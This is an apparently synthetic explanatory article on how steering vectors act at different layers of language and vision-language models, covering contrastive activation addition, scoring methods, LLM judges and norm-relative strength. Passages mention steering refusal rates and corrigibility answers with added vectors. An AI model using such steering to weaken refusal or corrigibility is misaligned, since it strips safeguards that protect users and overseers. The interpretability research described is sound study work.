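# How the effect of steering vectors varies across layers in language and multimodal models

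## What a steering vector is and how a layered model carries information

A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that researchers add to a neural network's internal activations while it runs, to change its output. The network's weights do not change, so its original behaviour returns when the vector is no longer added. Steering vectors can make a language model more or less likely to refuse a request, agree with its user or mention weddings. In a model that accepts images, they can change how it describes a photograph.

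These networks process their input in a long series of steps, or layers, and the vector has to be added at one of them. The same kind of vector can shift the output cleanly at one layer, do almost nothing at another and make the text incoherent at a third, so anyone using steering needs a way to choose the layer. Where steering succeeds or fails is also evidence about where the network uses a piece of information.

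### Layers and the residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts its input text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a vector for each one in a table. This vector, the token embedding, has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. The embedding then passes through the layers, each of which adds a vector to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running sum for each token the residual stream.

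Every layer has two parts, an attention part and a feed-forward part (usually "MLP", for multi-layer perceptron). Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of interpretability methods, write the work of layer l on the residual stream x as two additions, leaving out a rescaling step that comes before each part:

x_mid = x_l + Attention(x_l)

x_(l+1) = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

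Attention moves information between tokens. For each token, it computes weights over only that token and the earlier ones, takes a weighted average of their vectors, and adds a transformed version of the result to the token's residual stream. The MLP applies a non-linear transformation to each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the model multiplies the final token's vector by the unembedding matrix, which gives one score (a logit) for every entry in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. The model then picks a token, appends it to the text, and repeats the process.

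Because every step is an addition, the residual stream at any depth is the sum of the original embedding and the output of all earlier layers. Information stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some attention heads (the parallel units within attention) and some neurons remove information by writing its negative to the stream. They worked mostly with toy models of one or two layers and no MLPs. Large models have the same additive structure by construction, but experiments have to show how neatly they keep information apart. The additive structure also means that a steering vector added to the stream enters the next layer in the same way as anything an earlier layer wrote there.

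### Building a vector from pairs of examples

*Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli et al., 2023) developed a simple and widely used method, contrastive activation addition (CAA), on Meta's Llama 2 chat models. The method starts from multiple-choice questions with two answers, one of which shows the behaviour of interest. One question, for example, is whether the model consents to using more slang, as its developers would like. Answer A is to consent and answer B is to refuse, so A shows corrigibility, the willingness to accept modification.

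They run the model on the question twice, once with "(A)" at the end and once with "(B)", and record the residual stream at the answer letter in some layer L. Subtracting one vector from the other removes what the two runs have in common, which is nearly everything, since the inputs differ in a single token. They then do the same for the other questions in the set and take the mean:

v = (1/N) Σ [ a_L(question, answer with the behaviour) − a_L(question, opposite answer) ]

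Here N is the number of questions and a_L is the activation at layer L. The difference from a single pair also contains the difference between the letters A and B and anything specific to that question. Averaging over many pairs shrinks these parts, provided that the answer showing the behaviour is not always the same letter.

To steer, one adds the vector to the residual stream h of a token at the chosen layer:

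h ← h + αv

The number α is the steering coefficient. A positive value pushes towards the behaviour and a negative value pushes away from it.

Suppose the residual stream had two entries instead of thousands. In the first pair of runs, the activations are (3, 1) with the behaviour and (1, 2) without it, a difference of (2, −1). In the second pair, they are (2, 4) and (0, 1), a difference of (2, 3). The mean difference is v = (2, 1). Its first entry is larger because both differences have a 2 there, while their second entries have opposite signs and partly cancel. Now take a new prompt with h = (1, 3). Adding v to h with a coefficient of 1 gives (3, 4), a coefficient of 2 gives (5, 5), and a coefficient of −1 gives (−1, 2).

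If the steering vector were added at the very end of the network, its effect on the output would be easy to work out. Suppose the vocabulary holds only "yes" and "no", and the first entry is the score for "yes" and the second is the score for "no". The probability of "yes" is 12% without steering. It rises to 27% at α = 1, 50% at α = 2 and 73% at α = 3, and falls to 5% at α = −1.

### Where the method came from

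*Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) traces arithmetic on internal vectors to image generators, where moving along one direction made faces smile, and to the word2vec embeddings of 2013, where adding and subtracting word vectors could solve some analogies.

Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022), in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, used the name "steering vectors" for vectors they found by optimisation. For each target sentence, they started with a random vector and adjusted it by gradient descent until a small, 12-layer version of GPT-2 produced that sentence. They also tried injecting the vector at different places in the network, and the middle worked far better than either end.

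Activation Addition, a method from Turner and colleagues, needs no optimisation. It runs the model on two short prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and subtracts one set of activations from the other. Adding the resulting vector changed one model's continuation of "I hate you because" from an insult to "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". A single pair gives a noisy vector, however, and Panickssery and colleagues note that the method did not work consistently across behaviours and prompts. They instead averaged the differences over hundreds of pairs.

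### The choices in every experiment

A steering vector is usually added at the same layer it was taken from, but it can be added at a different one. Panickssery and colleagues, for example, also took a vector from layer 13 of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and added it at other layers. "Layer 13" can mean slightly different places in different papers, because some count from 0 and because Turner and colleagues add the vector to a layer's input while others add it to the output. Relative depth (0 for the first layer, 1 for the last) is more useful than the layer number for comparing models of different sizes.

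The next choice is which tokens receive the vector. CAA adds it at every position after the user's prompt, while Activation Addition adds it near the start of the prompt. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) compares four options in a Gemma model and a LLaMA model, using mean-difference vectors. The largest coefficients in those experiments vary widely with position:

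| Tokens that receive the vector | Gemma | LLaMA |
|---|---|---|
| Every prompt token | 5 | 5 |
| Last prompt token only | 50 | 80 |
| Every output token | 50 | 80 |
| Every token, prompt and output | 3 | 3 |

A coefficient of 10 is therefore modest in one set-up and outside the tested range in another. The number of edited tokens cannot fully explain this difference, because adding a vector to every output token had the same ceiling as adding one to a single prompt token. The relative strength of an edit depends on the coefficient, the length of the vector and the typical length of the residual stream at that layer, so the coefficient is hard to interpret on its own.

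Finally, the edit can be made at one layer, as in CAA, or at several. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) trained vectors by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. Vectors at all layers together could match a fully fine-tuned model, and no single-layer vector matched the all-layer version when the models sampled their answers from the predicted probabilities. But vectors that train together adapt to one another, which makes it difficult to credit any one layer with the gain. This is the reason to test layers one at a time, even where steering all of them would work better.

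### Why depth could matter

In a model with 32 layers, a vector added after layer 5 passes through 27 more layers. Attention can carry the change to later tokens, the MLPs can transform it substantially, and some components may cancel it. The effect on the output can be much larger or smaller than the original edit, and there is no simple way to calculate it in advance. After the last layer, only the unembedding remains. A vector added there raises the scores of words whose unembedding vectors point in a similar direction and lowers the scores of others, as in the "yes" and "no" example. These scores change by about the same amount at every step, whether or not the words fit the context.

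Sinii and colleagues saw this contrast in Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Their last-layer vector worked largely by making "To" more probable as the first word of the answer. Adding "To" to the end of the prompt, without the vector, gave about three quarters of the same improvement in accuracy. Vectors at earlier layers caused a change that drifted in direction as it passed through the network and did not turn into the vectors that training had found for later layers. These vectors were trained, so the details may not apply to CAA vectors, but the basic asymmetry follows from the architecture.

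Extraction is also limited in the early layers, because CAA can only extract a difference that the model has already computed. When Panickssery and colleagues plotted the activations for their question pairs, the points always separated by answer letter, but they separated by behaviour only from about a third of the way through the layers. A vector extracted before that point probably captures little of the behaviour. The same limit does not necessarily apply to where a vector is added, since the vector from layer 13 also worked at some earlier layers.

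### How a picture enters a language model

Vision-language models commonly consist of an existing language model with an image encoder and a projection in front. *LatentLens* (2026) describes the usual design, in which the encoder, a separate network already trained on images, converts the picture into a sequence of vectors. The projection maps each vector to the width of the language model's residual stream. The resulting image tokens join the text token embeddings in one sequence, which goes through the language model's layers.

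*Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that Google's Gemma 3 divides an image of 896 × 896 pixels into patches of 14 × 14 pixels, which makes a 64 × 64 grid of 4,096 patches. Averaging neighbouring patches reduces the grid to 16 × 16, so the language model receives 256 image tokens. A short question about the image might add fifteen or twenty text tokens.

Unlike a text token, an image token starts out as the output of a projection and does not correspond to an entry in the vocabulary. The directions that represent a concept in text tokens therefore may not represent it in image tokens.

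*Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes an arrangement in which the image tokens come before the text. Because tokens can't attend to later ones, the image tokens receive no information from the question. The model produces its answer at the text positions, so any image information that affects the answer must pass from the image tokens to the text tokens through attention at some layer. After the last layer where this happens, changing the image tokens no longer affects the answer.

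Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025), in *Line of Sight*, applied CAA to one such model, LLaVA-NeXT 7B, which connects a CLIP-family image encoder to the language model Vicuna 7B through a small two-layer projection. For each picture, they averaged the residual stream over all the image tokens. They took the mean for pictures of one class of object, subtracted the mean for another class, and added the difference at every image token.

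### Other ways to examine a layer

Steering is one of several methods for finding out what a layer contains, and much of the evidence comes from comparing it with the others. Another is the linear probe, a simple classifier trained on one layer's activations to predict a label, such as whether a statement is true. If the probe predicts the label accurately, the label is recoverable from that layer. Zhang and colleagues stress that this does not show that the model uses the information, and that in some cases the probe may have learned the task itself instead of finding information already present in the activations.

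The logit lens needs no training. It applies the model's own unembedding matrix to an intermediate layer, as though the network stopped there, and lists the words with the highest scores. In the two-entry example, applying it to h = (1, 3) at a middle layer would give "no" a probability of 88%. The method assumes that intermediate layers represent words in the same way as the final one. If a layer represents them differently, the lens may give a poor reading even when the layer contains the relevant information.

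Ablation tests whether the model's output still depends on part of its activations. The experimenter sets that part to zero, or to an average value, and measures how much worse the output gets. Unlike probing, this is a causal test, but some of the damage may occur because a residual stream full of zeros is an unusual input for the next layer.

Single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network designed to address this problem. It rebuilds a layer's activation x from a long list of components a, most of which must be zero for any given input. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖a‖₁, where x̂ is the rebuilt activation, the first term penalises errors and the second penalises using many components. Each component has its own direction in the residual stream, called an SAE feature, and many of these directions have a recognisable meaning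 such as "food". An SAE feature can itself serve as a steering vector. Using SAEs to compare layers requires a lot of training, since each layer normally needs its own SAE. Rajaram and colleagues trained theirs only at layers 8, 12, 16, 20 and 24.

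## How steering effect and coherence are scored

A layer sweep needs to measure at least how far the vector moves the output towards the target and how much it damages the output. Researchers measure the first with answer probabilities, classifiers or a language model acting as judge, and the second with perplexity, benchmarks or a judge model. Each method misses something, and an omission that hardly matters at one layer can distort the result at another.

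### Answer probabilities

The cheapest score comes from a multiple-choice question. The experimenter gives the steered model a question with answers (A) and (B), one of which shows the behaviour, and reads off the probability of each letter as the next token. A common score is the share that goes to the behaviour:

score = P(letter with the behaviour) / [P(A) + P(B)]

The model writes no text, so testing dozens of layers takes little time and nobody has to judge the output. For the same reason, the score doesn't measure coherence. Dividing one letter's probability by the total for both can even hide damage. Suppose the two letters have probabilities of 0.60 and 0.20 without steering, which gives a score of 0.75. If a strong vector cuts them to 0.006 and 0.002, the score is still 0.75, although the model now answers with either letter less than 1% of the time.

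Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) note in *Beyond Multiple Choice* that most research on steering vectors has used multiple-choice questions and toy tasks. A vector that changes which answer letter a model picks may have much less effect on a full reply. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) cite a 2024 evaluation by Pres and colleagues in which CAA was less effective under stricter tests than earlier work had reported.

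### Classifiers, perplexity and benchmarks

When the model writes freely, a separate program can score the text. Braun and colleagues steered summaries of chats, news articles and scientific papers, and scored their sentiment from −1 to 1 with both VADER, which uses a list of words with positive and negative ratings, and a small trained transformer. Other classifiers rated toxicity and readability. Such tools need little enough compute for large sweeps, and their scores do not depend on the wording of a judge's instructions.

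A classifier rates only one attribute and may be unreliable on text unlike its training data. Steering summaries towards toxicity had little effect until the strength reached about 2, and beyond that the summaries often repeated toxic words over and over. At a strength of 2 on the smallest Llama model, one toxicity classifier gave an average score of 0.27 and another gave 0.04. The two readability models also disagreed once the text had broken down.

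Perplexity is a common measure of fluency. A language model reads the finished text of T tokens and predicts each token x_t from the ones before it:

perplexity = exp[ −(1/T) Σ log P(x_t | earlier tokens) ]

If the model gives every token a probability of 1/10, the perplexity is 10. Lower values usually mean more natural text, but text that repeats one phrase can also have a low perplexity because it is easy to predict. Braun and colleagues therefore added Distinct-2, the number of different word pairs divided by the total number of pairs. "Very good very good very good" has five pairs of neighbouring words but only two different ones, so it scores 0.4. The word version of Distinct-2 was the measure most sensitive to moderate steering. However, it gives lower scores to vectors that succeed in making text simpler, because simple writing uses a smaller vocabulary and repeats words more often.

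Another approach is to run the steered model on a benchmark with known answers and measure how much its accuracy drops. Some studies set a capability budget, a limit on how far a vector may lower accuracy. Rajaram and colleagues used benchmarks to check their SAEs, though not their steering vectors. Replacing the activations of the image tokens with the SAE's reconstructions only slightly lowered accuracy on three visual question-answering tests, but doing so at every token brought accuracy close to chance, and the model no longer gave coherent responses. Damage that large is easy to detect with a benchmark, but benchmarks are less informative about milder damage to long answers, because many of their questions need only a word or a letter.

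### Language models as judges

Most recent studies of open-ended steering ask another language model to rate the output. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, built a large benchmark of this kind for two Gemma 2 models. For each concept, they took ten ordinary instructions, such as a request to explain natural selection, and generated up to 128 tokens at each of 14 steering strengths. GPT-4o-mini then gave each response three scores of 0, 1 or 2:

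- The concept score rates how well the response includes the target concept.
- The instruct score rates whether the response is on the topic of the instruction.
- The fluency score rates whether the text reads naturally.

Each score has its own prompt, and the judge writes a short explanation before giving a number. Wu and colleagues found that this worked much better than asking for the number directly. When they tried a single prompt for all the scores, the judge usually overlooked a missing concept if the response followed the instruction. Without the fluency score, a steered model can score well with fragments that mention both the concept and the topic but don't form sentences.

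Bas and Novak used GPT-4.1 to rate Llama 3.1 8B's responses across 50 behaviours for trait expression, coherence and relevance, each from 0 to 100. They computed each score from the probabilities the judge gave to different numbers, and treated a response as missing if the judge refused or put less than a quarter of its probability on numbers. This rule would make strong steering look slightly better than it is if the missing responses are mostly broken text. Bas and Novak warn that a judge may give higher scores to caricature, because an exaggerated pirate is easier to detect than a subtle one.

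Judges also make more obvious mistakes. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, found several responses that matched or nearly matched the target topic but received a concept score of 0 under the AxBench method. In a small trial, Danish bachelor students rated some aspects more generously than GPT-4o-mini did, but there was no clear sign that the judge favoured one steering method over another.

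The concept score also depends on the label that the judge receives, so a feature that steers the model well can still score low if its label names the wrong concept. The SAE features in AxBench had mostly automatic labels, and their overall score averaged 0.165 out of 2. Jørgensen and Hansen selected and relabelled features using the tags that people attach to posts on Stack Exchange's question-and-answer sites. For several of these sites, the scores came close to the AxBench average of 0.615 for LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning. Part of the low score in AxBench therefore probably came from poor labels.

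### Checking a judge against people

Rajaram and colleagues did more than most to test their judge. Their vectors, described in the previous section, push a picture of one class of object towards another class. *Line of Sight* reports results for 50 randomly chosen pairs of classes in its main text and for 200 in its appendix. For each picture, the researchers asked LLaVA-NeXT nine questions, including what the image shows, how large its subject usually is and how to explain it to a child. The model answered each question in up to 200 tokens, at several steering strengths.

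GPT-4o-mini rated the answers for steering and coherence, using separate prompts, and the study rescaled both scores to between 0 and 1. A flawless description of the target object would get the maximum on both. An empty answer would get the lowest coherence score but a neutral steering score, since it describes neither object. The steering score alone could therefore make a broken model look partly steered.

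The coherence score was validated against human judgments on a sample of 600 outputs, 100 from each coherence grade and 100 controls without steering. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, saw two answers to the same question side by side and chose the more coherent one. Each pair received ten labels. How often workers preferred one answer to the other correlated strongly with the judge's grades for the two answers.

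The test of the steering score used a different task. Workers saw a question and the model's answer, and chose which of four concepts best fitted the answer: the target class, the original class or one of two unrelated classes. If the judge's scores are meaningful, people should choose the target class more often and the original class less often as the steering score rises. Their choices again agreed well with the judge.

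This is good evidence that the scores rank outputs roughly correctly, but weaker evidence about the size of the differences between them, so a rise from 0.2 to 0.4 may not matter as much to a reader as a rise from 0.6 to 0.8. The four options did not include "none of these", so workers had to pick a class even when an answer made no sense. Neither task asked whether the answer was true of the picture.

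### Combining scores

With two or three scores for every response, it is tempting to average them. An ordinary average lets a high score make up for a very low one, and a response full of the target concept but unreadable would still do fairly well. AxBench uses the harmonic mean instead:

overall = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruct + 1/fluency)

Scores of 2, 2 and 0.5 have an arithmetic mean of 4.5/3 = 1.5 but a harmonic mean of 3/(0.5 + 0.5 + 2) = 1.0, because the low score contributes most of the denominator. The harmonic mean approaches 0 as any one score does, however high the others are. The judge gives only whole-number scores to a single response, so in practice a response that fails completely on one measure scores 0 on that measure and 0 overall.

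The overall score also depends on whether one combines the scores before or after averaging over responses. Suppose one response scores 0 for concept and 2 for the rest, and another scores 0 for fluency and 2 for the rest. Both have a harmonic mean of 0, so their average is 0. Averaging each type of score first would give 1 for concept, 1 for fluency and 2 for the remaining score, with a harmonic mean of 1.2, even though neither response is good. Jørgensen and Hansen describe the stricter order, in which each response gets its overall score first.

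Wu and colleagues chose the best steering strength for each concept on half the instructions and reported its score on the other half. Using the same responses for both steps would have inflated the result, since one of the 14 strengths was likely to do well by luck. Jørgensen and Hansen used 20 instructions and 20 strengths, and repeated the split many times to reduce noise.

### The trade-off curve

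A single overall score requires deciding in advance how much weight to give coherence. The alternative is to plot the steering score against the coherence score, with one point for each steering coefficient, so that the points for one layer form a curve. The best points make up the Pareto frontier, where no other tested setting is better on one score without being worse on the other. Rajaram and colleagues compared sets of vectors this way.

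Increasing the coefficient usually strengthens the steering effect only up to a point. In Bas and Novak's experiments, all at layer 15, trait expression rose at small coefficients, peaked and then declined, while coherence and relevance only fell. Two coefficients on either side of the peak can therefore give the same trait score with very different coherence. Over all trials, coherence averaged 49.3 with steering and about 88 with prompting, but these averages do not show how well steering would have done at its best coefficient.

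Comparing layers at one coefficient can give the wrong answer. Suppose a sweep produced these results at two layers:

| Coefficient | Layer 10: steering | Layer 10: coherence | Layer 20: steering | Layer 20: coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.1 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.3 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.6 | 0.90 |
| 8 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.70 |

The whole curves suggest a small advantage for layer 20 over layer 10. At a coherence of 0.90, layer 20 reaches a steering score of 0.6, compared with 0.5 for layer 10. At a steering score of 0.8, layer 20 keeps a coherence of 0.70, compared with 0.60. Because layer 20 needs a coefficient about four times as large, testing both layers at a single coefficient is misleading. An experimenter who tested only a coefficient of 2 would conclude that layer 10 steers far better, while one who tested only 8 would conclude that layer 10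 does not work at all.

The curves in AxBench differ in shape between layers. Stronger steering always lowered the instruct score. The concept score rose and then fell at the earlier of the two layers tested in each model, but rose more or less steadily at the later layer. So a fixed coefficient can be past the peak at one layer and still too weak at another. For this reason, Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, treat the steering result as a function of both layer and coefficient. They found a broad region of settings that worked well for some concepts, while for others a small change in either the layer or the coefficient sharply worsened the result. They argue that researchers who fixed the layer or coefficient have often blamed the vector for poor results caused by the setting.

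Scores differed between layers even after Wu and colleagues had chosen the best strength for each concept. Mean-difference vectors had an average overall score of 0.297 at layer 10 of the smaller Gemma model and 0.178 at layer 20. In the larger model, they scored 0.322 at layer 20 and 0.158 at layer 31. Harder concepts at the later layers are unlikely to explain the gap. Each layer had its own list of 500 concepts, but prompting, which does not involve a layer, scored 0.698 and 0.731 on the two lists for the smaller model and 1.075 and 1.072 on those for the larger. The earlier layers probably do have an advantage, but two layers per model are too few to show which layer is best.

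The coefficients tested at each layer to plot a curve have to range from values with almost no effect to values that make the output clearly break down. Otherwise, the best setting may lie outside the tested range.

### Fluent text that is wrong

A response can be coherent but false, and the usual scores do not measure this. In one AxBench example, a Gemma model was steered towards "positive sentiments and descriptions of enjoyable experiences" and asked to explain natural selection. It called natural selection "a resounding success" and praised the participants for their enthusiasm. The judge gave the response 1 for concept, 1 for instruction and the maximum of 2 for fluency, for an overall score of 1.2. The judge is told to ignore how informative the text is when scoring fluency and to consider only the topic when scoring instruction, and none of the three scores measures whether the answer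 is correct.

Summaries make such errors easier to find because readers can check them against the source. Braun and colleagues tested 13 Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. They added mean-difference vectors at middle-to-late layers, without searching for the best layer, at strengths from −5 to 5. The vectors effectively changed sentiment, topic and readability, but strengths above 2 in either direction badly damaged the text.

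They describe two stages of damage. First, the model invents facts that suit the steering direction. In one example, the unsteered model reported that the airline Finnair had backtracked after social media criticism of its flights over Ukraine. When steered towards positive sentiment with a strength of 1.5, the model wrote that Finnair had earned praise for reassuring its passengers. A sentiment classifier would count this as a success. At higher strengths, the model repeats words associated with the steering direction until the text no longer makes sense.

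Invented facts were measured by counting contradictions of the source in 25 news summaries per setting. With the 1-billion-parameter Llama model, steering towards negative sentiment at a strength of 1.5 raised the count from 4 to 10, while steering towards complex language at the same strength raised it from 4 to 7. With the 8-billion-parameter model, the counts rose from 1 to 3 for sentiment and from 1 to 2 for readability. The samples are small, and the differences for the larger model could easily be due to chance. But it makes sense that sentiment steering does more harm, since changing a summary's sentiment can require changing its content, while changing its readability only requires different wording.

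They also asked GPT-5-mini to rate 250 summaries for fluency and for faithfulness to the source, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Steering strength | Fluency | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| 1 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| 1.5 | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 0.27 | 0.37 |

Here fluency falls first, which does not fit the two stages well. The judge's rating of the text's simplicity rose from 0.17 at a strength of −1 to 0.92 at 1, so the summaries probably come from the readability vector, which leads to less invented content. The two scores fall at different rates, so one cannot replace the other. Combining moderate steering with prompting for the same attribute gave the best balance of control and quality.

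Experiments on image descriptions can aim to make the model describe an image falsely. When Rajaram and colleagues steered LLaVA-NeXT towards "pizza" on a photograph of a chicken, the model first described a roast chicken and then, with stronger steering, a sliced pizza with a thick crust and red sauce on a wooden table. The pizza description deserves high scores for both steering and coherence because it matches the target and is fluent, even though the photograph shows a chicken.

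Their ablation test uses the same coherence score. It sets all the image tokens to zero at one layer and rates the description the model then writes. If the score stays high, the model can still write well-formed text without the image tokens from that layer on. Checking whether the text still describes the right picture requires a separate measure of accuracy.

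## How steering strength is compared across layers

Layers need different coefficients partly because the norm of the residual stream, ‖x‖ = √(x₁² + x₂² + …), is usually much larger late in the network than early on. The same added vector changes the stream proportionally less when the stream's norm is larger. Steering vectors also differ in norm from layer to layer.

### How the residual stream grows

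In GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer OpenAI model, the residual stream gets about 4.5% longer at each layer from layer 5 to layer 41. Over 36 layers, this multiplies its length by 1.045^36, or nearly 5. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) also reports rapid growth in Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. In some EleutherAI models, however, the stream gets shorter in the later layers.

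Growth is the expected result of repeated addition. If a layer adds an update u to the stream x, then

‖x + u‖² = ‖x‖² + ‖u‖² + 2x·u

The last term is zero if the update is at right angles to the stream and positive if it points partly the same way. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) points out that the stream gets longer in both cases. An update at right angles must be about 30% as long as the stream to lengthen it by 4.5%, because √(1.045² − 1) ≈ 0.30. A longer stream needs a longer update to turn it by the same angle.

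In late layers, updates often do not grow in proportion to the residual stream. Csordás and colleagues compared the length of each layer's update with the length of the stream in Llama 3.1 70B. The ratio was fairly steady in the first half of the network, fell sharply near the middle and rose again only in the last few layers. A likely cause is weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training, which discourages late layers from adding long vectors to the stream.

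The growth can also be uneven. In Qwen2.5-7B, *Selective Steering* (2026) found a fast rise in the early layers, a stable middle and a steep rise near the output. In a related vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) reports average lengths from 244 to 391 within layers 22 to 24. This 60% difference would take about 11 layers at GPT-2 XL's rate. A coefficient that suits one layer may therefore be wrong two layers later.

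### Relative strength

Relative strength compares the added vector with the stream it enters:

η = ‖αv‖ / r

The ratio η is the length of the scaled steering vector αv divided by r, the mean length of the unsteered residual stream at that layer. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) reports this ratio for CAA vectors. If αv has a length of 10, η is 0.20 at a layer where r = 50 and 0.05 at a layer where r = 200. To bring η back to 0.20 at the second layer, the coefficient α would have to be four times as large.

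The ratio matters more than the absolute length because of a rescaling step. Before each attention part and each MLP, most current models bring the residual stream to a standard length. Leaving out some learned factors, a common version is

norm(x) = √d · x / ‖x‖

where d is the number of entries in x. Multiplying the whole input by 4 makes no difference to the result, so a push of 40 on a stream of length 200 gives the next attention part the same input as a push of 10 on a stream of length 50, if the directions are the same. A push of 10 on the longer stream gives it a much smaller change. When the steering vector is at right angles to the stream, an η of 0.20 turns the stream by about 11 degrees and an η of 0.05 turns it by about 3.

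An average length is only useful if most tokens are close to it. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) measured the stream's length at the last token of 5,918 question-and-answer pairs. From the fourth layer of Llama 3.1 8B onwards, the standard deviation was between 1.7% and 8% of the mean. At 8%, a push with an average η of 0.20 would have an η between about 0.19 and 0.22 for most tokens. The spread was wider in some layers of Gemma 2 2B. Aparin and Gaintseva also found much larger variation in Gemma than in Llama or Qwen models in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026). They suspect that Gemma's extra rescaling steps cause this.

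*The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) reports that the length of the first token's residual stream vector in Llama 3.1 8B peaks at layer 2, at about 310 times the usual level. In a prompt of 100 tokens, one such token would raise the average to about four times the length of the others, making η look four times too small. It makes sense to leave this token out and average only over the kind of tokens that receive the steering vector, such as image tokens when those are being steered.

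### Choosing the unit

Researchers set the length of the added vector in several ways. Some multiply the raw mean difference by a coefficient, as CAA does. Others first rescale the vector to length 1, then multiply it by a coefficient. Others scale it in proportion to the length of the residual stream, which fixes η directly. The table compares these methods at two hypothetical layers, one with r = 50 and a raw vector of length 10, the other with r = 200 and a raw vector of length 30.

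| Setting | Push at the first layer | η | Push at the second layer | η |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw vector × 1 | 10 | 0.20 | 30 | 0.15 |
| Unit vector × 10 | 10 | 0.20 | 10 | 0.05 |
| 0.20 × stream length | 10 | 0.20 | 40 | 0.20 |

Differences between activations tend to get larger as the activations do, so a steering vector left at its original length partly corrects for the growth of the residual stream across layers. Scaling the vector to unit length removes this correction.

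*FearCaut-Qwen* argues for using the raw difference. It steers with the mean difference between the model's activations for frightening and neutral scenes, which makes the model more likely to call an earthquake-damaged building unsafe. A coefficient of 1 then equals one difference that occurs in the data. The raw vectors are 33 to 59 long. A coefficient of 1 in units of stream length (η = 1) would add a vector about seven times as long, which would probably produce broken text. This is a good reason not to use η = 1 as the default, but an experimenter could set η to 0.14 instead. If the shortest raw vector belongs to the layer with the shortest stream, the raw vectors have an η of about 0.14 at one end of the range and 0.15 at the other, so the two units would agree closely across these three layers.

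Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, found that the norms of raw mean-difference vectors ranged from 0.12 to 0.27 of the residual stream's norm in five Qwen3 models, with no clear dependence on model size. The same raw coefficient could therefore be more than twice as strong in one model as in another.

*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) goes a step further and scales the push to each token's own length:

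h ← h + α‖h‖v̂

where v̂ is the steering vector rescaled to length 1. Every token then gets exactly the same relative push. If the first token is among those edited, however, a spike in its length leads to an equally large spike in the added vector. The coefficients in these experiments run from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, which may be too coarse for some vectors. The only fear settings that left the model in *FearCaut-Qwen* usable were half a raw vector in either direction, an η of about 0.07.

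Another option is to match the angle by which steering turns the activation at each layer. *Angular Steering* (2025) rotates the activation by a chosen angle. Angles have a natural upper limit, whereas the coefficients used to add a steering vector have none and need tuning at each layer. For small pushes, angle and η are nearly interchangeable. A push at right angles to the activation lengthens it by only 2% when η is 0.20, but when η is 1, the push turns the activation by 45 degrees and lengthens it by 41%.

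Aparin and Gaintseva separated the effects of direction and length in seven models. Linear probes detected concepts such as sentiment and toxicity about as well after the researchers rescaled all activations to the same length, while probes given only the length stayed near chance. Length still affected text quality. When they rotated the residual stream strongly towards the concept, letting its length grow by 20% gave lower perplexity than keeping the original length. They steered only at a relative depth of 0.75, so the results do not show whether equal angles have equal effects at different layers.

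### SAE features in two Gemma models

*Look Before You Steer* (Khan, Channawar and colleagues, 2026), a study of refusal in Gemma 2, shows how a shared set of coefficients can complicate a comparison between layers. The researchers wanted to predict how large a coefficient each SAE feature would need, and worked mainly with the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter models. At each layer, they selected features that were active more often on safety-related prompts than on neutral text and that also changed the model's output distribution.

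In one study, researchers added each feature's direction to the residual stream with coefficients of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10 and 20, and ran the model on 100 safety-related prompts. They counted a feature as steerable at the smallest coefficient that raised the refusal rate by at least 10 percentage points. A filter removed answers with fewer than five tokens, more than 15 repetitions of a token in a row or very high perplexity. At layer 20, it removed about 24% of the results.

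| Model and layer | Relative depth | Features tested | Never reached the threshold | Median coefficient needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, layer 20 | 0.77 | 100 | 12 | 3 |
| 2B, layer 22 | 0.85 | 100 | 27 | 3 |
| 2B, layer 24 | 0.92 | 100 | text collapsed | – |
| 9B, layer 20 | 0.48 | 75 | 2 | 3 |
| 9B, layer 36 | 0.86 | 100 | 46 | 5 |

The medians leave out features that never reached the threshold, so they understate how much harder steering was at the deeper layers. At layer 36 of the 9B model, nearly half the features are missing from the median.

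Khan and colleagues attribute the collapse at layer 24 to stronger steering. The residual stream had a norm of about 75 at layer 22 and about 188 at layer 24, and they conclude that the same coefficients pushed about 2.5 times harder at layer 24. This does not follow from the paper's formula, h′ = h + αv, which does not scale the added vector by the norm of h. If v has norm 1, a coefficient of 20 gives an η of 20/75 = 0.27 at layer 22 and 20/188 = 0.11 at layer 24, so the push relative to the residual stream is 2.5 times weaker at layer 24.

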